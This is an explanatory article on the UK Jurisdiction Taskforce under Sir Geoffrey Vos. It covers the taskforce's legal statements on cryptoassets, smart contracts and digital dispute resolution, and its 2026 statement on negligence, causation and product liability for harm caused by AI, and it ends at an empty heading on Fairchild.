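# Sir Geoffrey Vos, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce and legal liability for AI

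## What is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, and what did it do before it turned to AI?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a group of judges, lawyers and officials that publishes expert opinions on how English law applies to new technology. It started in 2019 with cryptoassets such as bitcoin. In July 2026 it published an opinion on who is liable in English law when artificial intelligence causes harm. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales until he retired that October, chaired the group from its early days and made the case for its work in his speeches. The taskforce calls its opinions legal statements. They don't bind courts, but a High Court judge adopted the reasoning of the first one within a month, and Parliament legislated on the same point six years later.

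### Vos, the taskforce and its backers

Vos was Chancellor of the High Court from 2016 to 2021 and then became Master of the Rolls. The Master of the Rolls is Head of Civil Justice, presides over the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal and ranks second to the Lady Chief Justice, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026).

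English law means the law of England and Wales. Much of it is common law, which judges make case by case and extend to new facts by analogy with earlier decisions. Private law governs claims between people or companies, as distinct from crime and regulation. It includes contract, the law of enforceable promises, and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as carelessly injuring a stranger. The victim of a tort can claim compensation without having had an agreement with the wrongdoer.

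The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce lists ten people on its website. Three are judges: Vos, Lord Justice Snowden and Sir Antony Zacaroli. The others include two barristers, David Quest and Lawrence Akka, a fintech specialist from the law firm Linklaters, a member of the Law Commission (the public body that recommends law reform) and an observer from the Financial Conduct Authority. The taskforce describes itself as industry-led and independent, but there is some reason to doubt the "industry-led" label, because it belongs to LawtechUK, a programme funded by a Ministry of Justice grant.

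Sources disagree about when the group began. Its own website gives 2020, Wiggin's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sets out future plans* gives 2018, and Vos (2026), in *Property (digital assets)*, spoke of its "inception in 2019". The 2020 date cannot be right, because the group issued a consultation paper in May 2019 and its first legal statement that November. The 2018 date is when its parent body, then called the LawTech Delivery Panel, was founded, as A&O Shearman's *UK Legal Statement on CryptoAssets and Smart Contracts* (2019) confirms. The government, the judiciary and the Law Society set up that panel, according to Akin Gump's *Landmark Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts* (2019), and the taskforce was one of six under it. The parent body had become LawtechUK by April 2021, which probably explains the website's date.

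In his foreword to the *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* by Akka, Quest and colleagues (2019), Vos wrote that it was not his role as a judge, nor the taskforce's, to endorse the contents. The taskforce chose the questions and ran the consultation, which drew over 140 written responses. Four barristers then wrote the answers under their own names. They said they did not intend to give legal advice or to say how the law should develop. Judges are free to ignore the statement, but those who find it persuasive get a worked argument, with authorities attached, that would otherwise have had to wait for a litigant willing to pay for it.

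### Why Vos wanted legal statements

Vos (2025), in *The International Jurisdiction Taskforce*, traced the idea to a lecture he gave in Liverpool on 2 May 2019. Businesses were building markets on bitcoin and similar assets, but nobody could say with confidence whether English law treated those assets as property. He wanted the legal profession to answer that question. He proposed quick and simple legislation if they were not property, and thought the common law could settle most of the remaining questions if they were.

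Much of the 2019 statement's appeal was its speed. Courts answer only the questions litigants bring them, and law reform is slow. The Law Commission did not publish its final report on digital assets until June 2023, whereas the 2019 statement came out six months after the Liverpool lecture. Vos credits the statement with giving the market certainty while the Commission worked.

His other reason was commercial. Parties to a contract can generally choose which country's law governs it, even if they have no connection with that country, and Vos expects serious investors to keep doing so when they deal on a blockchain. He wants them to choose English law. He conceded that this is ironic, since many people took up crypto to get away from banks and brokers. Ministers share the commercial aim. Rose (2026), in *Government English law strategy highlights legal regulation review*, reports a five-year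 government strategy, published on 1 December 2026, to make English law the "governing law of choice" for the technologies and industries driving growth.

The taskforce has the job of promoting English law, but it also commissions opinions on whether English law is up to the task, so it has an interest in the answer being yes. That is a reason to read the arguments as well as the conclusions. The 2019 argument holds up fairly well under scrutiny.

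### The 2019 statement: is a bitcoin property?

The legal statement begins by describing what a cryptoasset is. Functionally, it is two pieces of data, one public and one private. The public piece records information such as the asset's value and history. The private piece, called the private key, is a secret number the holder uses to sign transfers. A network of computers checks each transfer and adds it to a shared ledger, so that nobody can spend the same asset twice. In a system like Bitcoin, no company runs the ledger and no contract binds the participants, who follow common rules.

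Whether such a thing is property matters because a property right can be enforced against anyone, while a personal right, such as a right under a contract, can be enforced only against someone who has taken on a duty. An owner can claim a stolen asset from someone who later acquires it, and usually ranks ahead of ordinary creditors if whoever holds the asset becomes insolvent. Rules on inheritance, trusts and bankruptcy also depend on whether something is property.

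English law has no general definition of property. Akka and his co-drafters therefore took the test that Lord Wilberforce had set out in *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth*, a House of Lords case of 1965, and went through it:

- The right must be definable, and third parties must be able to identify it. The public data does both.
- Third parties must be able to take it over. Cryptoassets exist to change hands, and the private key lets its holder, and nobody else, deal with the asset.
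- It must have some permanence or stability. The last hour or so of Bitcoin transactions is open to revision, and a dispute over the rules can split a system in two. The drafters thought an established system stable enough all the same, since conventional assets also decay or disappear.

An asset that passed the test might still be disqualified for another reason, and the taskforce took two possible reasons seriously. One was that courts have been reluctant to treat pure information as property, because many people can know it at once. If Alice tells Bob a secret, both have it. The taskforce answered that the value of a cryptoasset lies in what the data allows its holder to do, and the ledger stops two people from doing it with the same asset. It accepted that a private key by itself is therefore not property, because it is only information.

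English law traditionally sorts personal property into two classes. Things in possession are tangible objects, such as a painting. Things in action are rights that the holder can enforce by suing, such as a debt. A bitcoin is not tangible, and its holder has nobody to sue, because nobody in the system owes the holder anything. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), Lord Justice Fry said that there was no third class. On that view, a bitcoin seems not to be property at all.

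The Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts addressed this problem by reading the old case closely. The case concerned company shares that a bankrupt had pledged for a loan. Everyone agreed that the shares were property, and the dispute was over whether they were things in action under the Bankruptcy Act 1883. Fry's remark was therefore not part of the basis for the decision, and he had in any event used "things in action" loosely, to mean everything intangible. The Legal Statement also cited intangibles that courts had already accepted as property, including milk quotas and an EU carbon emissions allowance, and the Patents Act 1977, under which a patent is personal property but not a thing in action. It concluded that a cryptoasset, if it needs a class, belongs in a third one.

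The weak point was a 2014 Court of Appeal decision, *Your Response v Datateam*, in which Lord Justice Moore-Bick found it "very difficult to accept" that the common law recognised intangible property other than things in action. The Legal Statement distinguished the case because it concerned a database, which is information, and remedies that depend on physical possession. The distinction is a good one, but the judge's doubt remained on record.

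Not every answer favoured the industry. Because nobody can possess a cryptoasset, a lender cannot take one as a pledge, though a mortgage or a charge is possible. The drafters also reasoned that a transfer on the ledger destroys the old asset and creates a new one. Suppose Chuck obtains Alice's key and sends her coins to Bob. On this analysis Bob owns a new asset, whereas Alice would still own a stolen painting and could demand it back from him even if he were innocent. The drafters offered only tentative factors for deciding which country's law governs an asset with no particular location, and said that legislation would be the best solution.

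### The 2019 statement: is a smart contract a contract?

A smart contract is an agreement that computer code carries out, at least in part, without human intervention. Under English law, the parties to any contract must agree on sufficiently certain terms, intend to be legally bound, and each give something of benefit. The contract rarely has to be in writing or any other particular form. Akka and colleagues saw no reason why a smart contract could not meet these requirements.

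The legal effect of the code depends on what the parties intended. Some parties write an ordinary agreement and use code only to perform it. If the code then misfires, the written terms determine who is in the wrong. Others let the code itself define their obligations, and a court would nearly always hold them to what the code does. The hardest case is a deal that exists only in code, because the code cannot show whether anyone agreed to it, so a judge has to look at the parties' conduct. If Alice puts an automatic investment program on a public platform and advertises it, and Bob sends it a cryptoasset, she has made an offer to the world and he has accepted it. If Bob stumbled on the same program in her test environment, there is probably no contract.

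The parties also don't need to know each other's names, just as a seller and the highest bidder don't at an auction. Under the statement, courts can still intervene for fraud, duress or mistake, so "code is law" does not keep judges out.

### From a ransom demand to an Act of Parliament

The taskforce published the statement on 18 November 2019. At the launch, Vos called it a "watershed for English Law", according to Trowers & Hamlins' *UKJT issues legal statement on the Status of Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts*. The statement's first test in court came on 13 December.

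The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's case summary, *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), describes how hackers encrypted a company's computers and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The company's insurer, AA, paid 109.25 bitcoins, worth 950,000 US dollars, and then traced 96 of them to an address linked to the exchange Bitfinex. It asked the High Court to freeze those 96 with a proprietary injunction, an order that protects a claimant's own property, so Mr Justice Bryan had to decide whether bitcoins were property. He applied the *Ainsworth* test, adopted the taskforce's reading of *Colonial Bank*, and granted the order. Simmons & Simmons' *Cryptoassets are property* notes that he called it "fallacious" to assume that English law recognises only the two traditional classes of property. Earlier judges had made orders over cryptocurrency without examining in depth whether it was property.

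The decision did not settle the question for good. AA applied without notice to the other side, for fear that the hackers would move the coins, so the judge heard no opposing argument. He needed to find only a serious issue to be tried. And a High Court judge cannot overrule the Court of Appeal, where Moore-Bick's doubt came from. The ruling did show that a judge under time pressure would use a legal statement.

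Parliament came much closer to closing it with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025. The Act resulted from six years of legal statements, judgments and Law Commission work, including a 2023 report that recommended legislation. It is only a few lines long, and its one operative idea is that a thing is not barred from being property "merely because" it falls into neither traditional class, which removes the *Colonial Bank* obstacle. The Act does not declare any particular asset to be property, so a court must still ask whether the asset has the right characteristics. The 2019 statement took almost exactly the same approach, with no automatic bar and a general test for the judge to apply. At a reception in March 2026 to celebrate the Act, Vos said it had removed uncertainty "previously thought to exist".

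### How the 2021 dispute rules work

Knowing that a token is property does not help much if a lawsuit over it takes two years. On 22 April 2021 the taskforce published its own procedure for resolving disputes, the *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* by Akka, Quest and colleagues (2021). The rules provide for arbitration, in which the parties agree to be bound by the ruling of a private decision-maker instead of a court.

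The rules apply only where the parties have agreed to them in writing. They can do this by including the sentence "Any dispute shall be resolved in accordance with UKJT Digital Dispute Resolution Rules" in their contract or in the asset's code. They can add preferences about who decides and how, and can reserve particular issues, such as a valuation, for an expert instead of an arbitrator. The Society for Computers and Law, a charity, appoints the arbitrator or expert. It must consider the parties' preferences but does not have to follow them.

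In a hypothetical case that shows the order of events, Alice agrees to transfer 10,000 tokens to Bob when he delivers some software. A smart contract releases the tokens as soon as a data feed reports delivery. The feed reports delivery and Bob receives the tokens, but Alice complains that nothing usable arrived. Their contract includes the sentence above and allows anonymity.

Alice sends a notice of claim to Bob and to the Society, stating the remedy she wants and proposing how the fees will be paid. Bob has three days to respond, though he need not argue his case yet. The Society appoints an arbitrator, perhaps a lawyer who can read code. Alice and Bob must each prove their identity to her, but they can stay anonymous to each other. She can run the procedure almost entirely as she chooses, provided she acts fairly and gives both sides a reasonable opportunity to put their case. Neither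 side has a right to an oral hearing. Unless the parties have chosen another period, she must do her best to decide within 30 days of her appointment. She examines the ledger and the software, and finds for Alice.

The next step depends on how the parties built their system. The rules let the arbitrator operate, modify, sign or cancel a digital asset with any key available to her. If the tokens are in a wallet that her key controls, she can send them back herself. If Bob has moved them to his own wallet, she can only order him to return them, and Alice may have to enforce the award in court. Alice can do that in England and Wales or, under the New York Convention of 1958, in more than 165 countries. The arbitrator may disclose Bob's identity if enforcement requires it. Bob cannot appeal against the award on a point of law. The Convention would not apply if an expert had decided the matter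 instead.

It is hard to establish whether anyone has used the rules in a real dispute. The chief executive of Mattereum, a blockchain company, said at the launch that it intended to adopt them. Two months later, Covington's *The Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021) described both the rules and the appointing body as "untested". Vos had promised to consider within a year whether experience called for revision. In his November 2025 speech he called the rules revolutionary, cited no dispute decided under them, and said he suspected they would need amending. Awards are normally confidential, so a lack of known cases proves little. Still, regular use would probably have left more public evidence after four and a half years.

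### Later papers, and the turn to AI

The taskforce then published two more legal statements on digital assets. The first, in February 2023, covered issuing and transferring securities, such as shares and bonds, in digital form under English private law. The second, in April 2024, covered how digital assets are treated when their holder becomes insolvent, a subject to which the 2019 statement had given three paragraphs.

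On 19 March 2026, a panel led by Zacaroli published a report on control of digital assets. The taskforce had convened the panel at the Lord Chancellor's invitation (3VB, *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published*). The report guides judges and practitioners on how people control such assets in practice. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) stresses that the panel's report is not a legal opinion.

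By then the taskforce had been working on AI for over a year. It formed a subcommittee on the subject in December 2024, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, a solicitor who sat in the expert group behind the eventual statement. Vos announced the project publicly in March 2025. His reasons resembled those of 2019. He believed that doubt about liability was putting some professional firms off AI tools. The European Union had drafted a directive on AI liability and then withdrawn it, which left a suspicion that existing law had gaps. He also thought regulators needed a solid account of the common law to build on. In November 2025, before the draft was published, he said the statement might well find English law "well equipped" for AI harms.

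In 2019 the drafters faced one main obstacle, a judge's remark from 1885, and they expressly declined to go into areas where the answer depended on too many possible facts. Liability for careless harm, which the new assignment covered, is such an area. Matthew Lavy, one of the four 2019 drafters, led the team that took it on, and the taskforce launched the finished statement at the Law Society on 7 July 2026, as Hendersons' *Lucy McCormick Co-Authors UKJT Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports.

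Vos retired on 31 October 2026. Sir Colin Birss, until then Chancellor of the High Court and the judiciary's lead judge for AI, succeeded him as Master of the Rolls. The Master of the Rolls does not automatically chair the taskforce. Vos already chaired it when he was Chancellor, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls* does not list the taskforce among the bodies that the Master of the Rolls chairs.

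## Who must take care that AI does no harm, and what counts as careless?

The statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote for the taskforce deals with when people "who have not set out deliberately to cause harm" are liable for harm caused by AI they are responsible for (quoted in Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments*, 2026). It does not cover a criminal who uses AI as a weapon, but it does cover the company whose AI the criminal misused.

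The statement does not cover competition law, intellectual property, data protection, the formation of contracts by AI or the economic torts, which are wrongs such as persuading someone to break a contract. Whittaker says it also excludes issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. This exclusion presumably covers only the special rules of public law, because one of the statement's main examples is a National Health Service (NHS) trust, the public body that runs a hospital.

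### What counts as AI, and who is in the supply chain

The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The definition was already in the January draft, and HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains what the drafters meant by it. An autonomous technology can produce outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. Its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its user has only limited control over it. A system that learned from a million scans what tumours look like would count as AI, but a program that flags every shadow wider than six millimetres because an engineer wrote that rule would not. Autonomy comes in degrees, so some systems will be borderline, but this matters little because the drafters apply the same ordinary law whether or not a system counts as AI.

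Unlike a company, an AI system is not a person in English law, so it can't own things, make contracts or be sued. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue only a human being or a company, however independently the system acted.

Several parties may have a duty to take care that an AI tool does no harm. Suppose an NHS trust buys a tool for reading chest scans from an application developer, a company that makes products for a particular use. The developer built the tool on a general-purpose model licensed from a foundation model developer. The tool marks a scan of a patient, Carol, as clear, and the hospital's radiologist agrees. Nine months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan and has since spread. (This example combines the drafters' separate examples about a radiologist and an NHS trust.) Other companies may have supplied the training data or hosted the software.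 Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that none of these parties sees the whole chain. The foundation model developer may not know that a hospital is using its model, and the trust may know little about how the model was trained.

The drafters expect the contracts between companies in the chain to settle most of their disputes. The application developer might promise the trust that its tool will find 95% of tumours above a certain size. If the tool finds only 90%, the developer is in breach, however careful it was. The developer might also cap what it will pay, or promise to cover the trust's losses if a patient sues. The foundation model developer may refuse responsibility for whatever its customers build. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the application developer's position the "squeezed middle", because it may have to accept risk from its customers that it cannot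 pass on to its supplier.

Carol has signed none of these contracts, so she will probably have to rely on negligence.

### What Carol would have to prove

To prove negligence, Carol must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard the duty required, that this failure caused her loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. The drafters see "no conceptual reason" why these elements should not work for AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Causation has its own body of rules and can be hard to prove when the system is opaque.

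For many relationships, such as doctor and patient, earlier cases establish the duty. In a new situation, a judge has to reason by analogy. The kind of harm also matters. Carol's injury is physical. If the tool had instead wrongly predicted the price of copper and cost a trader money, the trader would have to show a special relationship in which the defendant had taken on responsibility towards him.

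### The radiologist and the trust

The radiologist owes Carol a duty of care whether or not he uses AI to read her scan, so the dispute would be over whether he breached it. English courts judge doctors by the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co expects the test to stay central in its *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which looks at the statement from the viewpoint of clinical negligence.

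If the radiologist saw the word "clear" and moved on to the next patient, he was probably negligent. If he studied the scan properly, had good grounds to trust the tool and missed something many competent radiologists would also have missed, he probably wasn't. Carol's claim against him would then fail, even though the tool was wrong and she was hurt.

The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, told ministers in June 2026 that doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. JMW's *AI in the NHS* calls the society's fears misplaced, because clinicians must use their own judgement to check a tool's suggestions anyway. That is a fair answer for errors a doctor can spot, but if a competent doctor could not have spotted the error, *Bolam* ought to protect him. The greater worry in that case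 is that Carol has nobody to claim from.

She could also sue the trust, on two possible grounds. One is vicarious liability, which holds an employer responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, so the trust pays if the radiologist was careless. The trust is not vicariously liable for the tool, because software has no legal personality and so cannot commit a wrong.

The other is a non-delegable duty. Someone who owes such a duty can give the work to a contractor but stays liable if the contractor does it carelessly. These duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, trace their modern definition to *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a 2013 Supreme Court case about a school swimming lesson that the council had outsourced. A hospital trust owes its patients such a duty. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not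 using AI* that diagnosis is an integral part of the care for which the trust has assumed responsibility. The trust therefore cannot escape liability to Carol by blaming the application's developer for the defect, even if it chose the tool carefully and trained its staff well.

This helps Carol a lot, but it may not cover every failure. In the drafters' example, the developer is to blame for the defect, and under *Woodland* the trust is liable for a contractor's negligence. If the developer was also careful, and the tool missed a tumour only because even good tools miss some, Carol's argument under *Woodland* is much weaker.

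After paying Carol, the trust can try to recover some of the money. Section 1 of the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets anyone who is liable for damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. The trust would have to show that the developer was also liable to Carol, which may be difficult. An indemnity clause in the purchase contract is safer. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, advises organisations to write a clear route of recovery into their contracts and to require the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover.

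### The two developers

Neither developer has met Carol, but the drafters say the application developer may owe her a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its product was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect, and that they would cause harm. The second condition matters most. Any radiologist would notice and ignore an outline drawn around a rib. But if the tool tended to miss faint tumours behind the heart, the radiologist might have no idea, and only the developer, with its test results, could warn him.

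Mandagere notes that the drafters cite *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case about a breast implant, as an example of liability divided between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product.

If there is a duty, Carol must still prove carelessness, which is difficult when the software learned from data and even its makers cannot say how it works. The drafters expect courts to look instead at the training data and at how the developer tested the resulting software. If a developer trained its tool on scans from one make of machine and sold it to hospitals using another without testing it there, it would have to explain why. If a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted how the tool went wrong, the claim may well fail.

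The drafters also think a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has been sending out software updates to deal with risks. They rely on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association*, a 2023 Court of Appeal decision. The court thought it arguable that the developers of cryptocurrency software owed duties of loyalty to owners who said that thieves had taken their coins, because the developers actively controlled the code and fixed its bugs. The court decided only that this point deserved a trial, and it did not decide whether a medical software company owes patients a duty of care.

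A&O Shearman sees an obvious risk of perverse incentives, since developers may leave a danger unfixed if fixing it makes them easier to sue. But the firm argues that neglecting updates is riskier still. A court may find a duty anyway, in which case the failure to update could be the breach, and an unrepaired tool is more likely to hurt someone. This argument seems right for the maker of a hospital tool, who probably owes a duty already. It is less convincing for a volunteer who has put free software online and does not yet owe anyone a duty, because the volunteer might be legally safer if they stopped maintaining it.

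Carol has a weaker claim against the foundation model developer. The drafters think such a company is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Such a model has so many uses that it may be hard to show that any particular one was foreseeable. On the drafters' reasoning, the company that turned the model into a medical product should have tested it for that purpose.

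The protection has limits. Mandagere reports that a foundation model developer may owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm, and mentions *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case that was still in progress in July 2026. The claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a user, Mr Raine, and that OpenAI should have had measures to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Conversation is clearly a foreseeable use of a chatbot. Similarly, if Carol sued a developer that had advertised its model as good at reading scans, the developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a hospital using it.

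### Misuse, and the comparison with knives

Carol's scan might instead have gone unread because a criminal had used a general-purpose model to break into the hospital's computers. English courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong, but they may do so where the defendant created the "source of danger". In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a ship had been sold for scrap and was likely to end up in a Bangladeshi breaking yard with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal held that a company involved in the sale had arguably taken on a duty of care by creating such a danger.

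The drafters consider it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable on this basis for making a system it knows can cause certain kinds of harm and releasing it without suitable safeguards. They expect such cases to be rare, and compare the developer to a knife manufacturer. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the manufacturer knows some buyers may stab people, but the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation between making the knife and the injury. Exceptions apply to AI that was "obviously dangerous" and to defendants who could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be", according to a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

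A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more serious and widespread damage than misuse of a knife. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument with guns as its central case. A person on a shooting spree soon causes more damage than he could ever pay for, so if only he is liable, most of the victims go uncompensated. The essay proposes making the seller liable for the excess, which English law does not generally do.

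Another difference matters more under current law. A knife maker loses control of the knife when it sells it, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It may well therefore have the power to prevent misuse, which the drafters' second exception requires. The rule about generality is also odd when applied to the strongest models, since they are general-purpose and may be the most dangerous when misused.

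Still, A&O Shearman gives two good reasons to think that few claims would succeed. English judges are very reluctant to recognise a duty owed to an indeterminate class of people, and a general-purpose model could harm almost anyone. Established developers also have extensive safeguards, which may be enough to show that they took reasonable care.

### What a careful professional does with AI

Lawyers, auditors and architects are in much the same position as the radiologist. They must use the skill and care of a competent member of their profession, including when they use AI. The skill and care required are "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", so a court will want expert evidence and will look at any guidance from the professional body.

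The drafters are more definite about some failings. A professional is likely to be in breach of duty if they use a new system for client work without properly checking the product and its provider, or put a client's confidential papers into a system that doesn't keep them secure. Someone has to test that the system suits the task, and the professional must understand it well enough to explain to the client, at least in broad terms, how it will work. A lawyer who has AI assess a client's chances of winning without telling the client has probably breached the duty, though telling the client does not excuse careless work.

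Finally, the professional must check the AI's output. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, highlight the drafters' example of a barrister who files submissions citing cases that the AI invented. The barrister has breached the duty of care and may also be in contempt of court. Vos had for some time been giving lawyers and judges a shorter version of this advice, telling them to understand what the AI is doing, keep private data out of public systems, and check the output in a way they can later prove.

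A lawyer can find out in a minute in a law library that a case is invented, but it is harder to check a tool that sees patterns no human can see. The January draft admits that due diligence and monitoring are easier to recommend than to do. It says a court might sometimes accept that there is a limit to what a professional can reasonably check, and at other times decide that the professional should not have used AI at all. This gives a hospital choosing a tool today very little guidance.

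A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. Vos had predicted such claims in March 2024, and the Law Gazette thought the point likely to interest lawyers. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the drafters' examples of a radiologist who doesn't use a reasonably priced system that is highly effective at finding cancerous tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a huge volume of similar transactions, and a solicitor with a huge number of documents to review who doesn't advise the client to consider an AI-assisted tool.

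A natural objection is that choosing between tools is a matter of professional judgement. A&O Shearman suggests that liability will probably arise only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome, but notes that the difference is smaller in some of the examples. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that a client may prefer to give up the benefit of AI to avoid its risks, so the professional's job is to explain the options competently.

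*Bolam* also gives some protection to professionals who are cautious about using AI. As long as a responsible body of radiologists still reads scans without AI, and has logical reasons for doing so, a radiologist who does the same is not negligent. That defence will weaken if the tools keep improving and most hospitals adopt them. Patients may more often complain about the trust's failure to provide AI than about the radiologist's failure to use it, since its radiologists don't decide what the hospital buys.

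### When the victim was careless too

If the claimant's own fault contributed to the harm, the court can reduce the damages by whatever amount it thinks just and equitable. This is called contributory negligence, and it can never defeat a claim entirely. It is separate from a contribution claim, which divides the damages among defendants. Carol could hardly have checked her own scan, but if she had ignored letters asking her to come back for another one, a court might well reduce her damages.

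The drafters expect the defence to matter mostly against businesses, such as one that ignored the instructions supplied with a system or failed to step in when the first errors appeared. It can also reduce a private individual's damages, though this is less likely. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the example of a driver whose AI suggests a route across soft, tidal sands. The driver knows of the hazard but drives onto the beach anyway and gets stuck. A court would probably reduce any award for the cost of recovering the car.

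### Why strict liability rarely helps

If everyone took reasonable care and nobody gave a contractual guarantee, the general rule is that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so Carol bears her own loss. The main exception is strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A claimant under the Act must prove that a defect in a product caused death, personal injury or damage to private property, but not that anyone was careless.

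The difficulty is the word "product", which section 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines as "any goods or electricity", including components of other products. Section 45 extends "goods" to such things as substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles, but does not mention software. Clyde & Co reports the drafters' view that AI is not electricity merely because electrical processes convey its outputs, and their view that English law has not generally treated standalone software as a product. The Act may cover a smart fridge, including its AI, because the fridge is tangible.

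Oddly, Carol's rights may therefore depend on how the hospital bought the tool. If it came built into a scanner, she may have a claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, although she would still have to show that missing her tumour made the scanner defective. If the hospital subscribed to the same tool and ran it over the internet, she probably has no claim under the Act. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition.

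## How can a claimant prove that AI caused a loss, and who answers for what a chatbot says?

Carol, the patient whose tumour an AI tool missed, must prove that someone's carelessness caused her injury. Under the but-for test, courts ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's breach of duty. Carol must show that, more likely than not, it would have been avoided, a standard of proof called the balance of probabilities.

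### The but-for test in numbers

Suppose the application developer carelessly trained its tool without any scans from the hospital's make of machine. Experts train a corrected version and try it on 100 scans showing tumours like Carol's. It finds the tumour in 70 of them. (All figures in this example are invented.) If her doctors would have acted on a warning and cured her, proper training would probably have prevented her injury. She passes the test and recovers her full damages rather than 70%.

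If the corrected version finds only 40 of the 100, she fails the test and gets nothing, even though proper training would have saved 40 in every 100 patients. The House of Lords took this all-or-nothing approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay.

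Nobody in this example had to find out why the tool missed the tumour. Often the AI's workings don't matter. If the radiologist never looked at the scan, the court only needs to know what a competent radiologist would have seen. According to HSF Kramer, the January draft made the same point.

Opacity becomes a problem when the claim depends on how the AI would have behaved with different inputs, better training or tighter guardrails (limits meant to prevent certain outputs). It may be impossible to find out why the AI produced the original output or what a better system would have done. In a passage quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the draft described these difficulties as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields.

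### When the evidence is missing

Judges can draw inferences from the evidence they have. If a tool's error rate doubled the day after an update, a judge might infer that the update caused the increase.

Judges can also consider who is at fault for missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer should have measured the noise on its ships but hadn't, which made it hard to prove how much noise a worker with hearing loss had endured. The Court of Appeal said that where a defendant's breach of duty has made proof difficult, the judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the drafters would apply this to a developer that should have made its product record certain inputs, or a professional who should have written down why they trusted an output.

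Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026), which explains the draft to start-ups, warns that courts "might assume the worst" about a company that can't explain what happened. This advice is useful but slightly overstates the rule, because the claimant still needs some evidence that the judge can view benevolently, and may first have to show that a careful company would have kept the missing record.

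Experiments can fill other gaps. A&O Shearman notes that experts could compare how a system behaves with different inputs or guardrails. This may make AI easier to investigate than a person. An expert can't have a radiologist repeat the original reading under identical conditions, but can give an AI tool the same scan a thousand times, with and without the disputed setting. If the answers vary, the expert can report how often each one occurs as a percentage, which suits a legal test based on probability.

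This works only if somebody has kept the system as it was, and developers often replace their systems. Enyo Law advises lawyers to consider early whether they can preserve audit logs, metadata, testing documents and model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs.

### When several parties were careless

The final statement added a rule, material contribution to damage, that the draft had not discussed. It covers cases where several wrongdoers together caused a harm but none was a but-for cause of it. Courts already use it in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and Mishcon de Reya reports that the Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a more general principle.

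Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the drafters' example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push pollution above a threshold. As they describe it, the example doesn't quite show why the rule is needed. If both discharges were needed to cross the threshold, removing either one would have kept pollution below it, so each discharge is already a cause under the but-for test.

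Suppose there are three plants, each discharging 40 tonnes, and the damage begins at 70. Any two plants would have caused the damage, so each operator can truthfully say that its own plant made no difference. The rule stops all three from escaping liability on that ground. It could do the same if a model developer, an application developer and a hospital had each made a careless mistake, and the tool would have failed even if one of them had been careful. Carol would still have to show that their carelessness, taken together, had made a difference.

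### Could *Fairchild* help?

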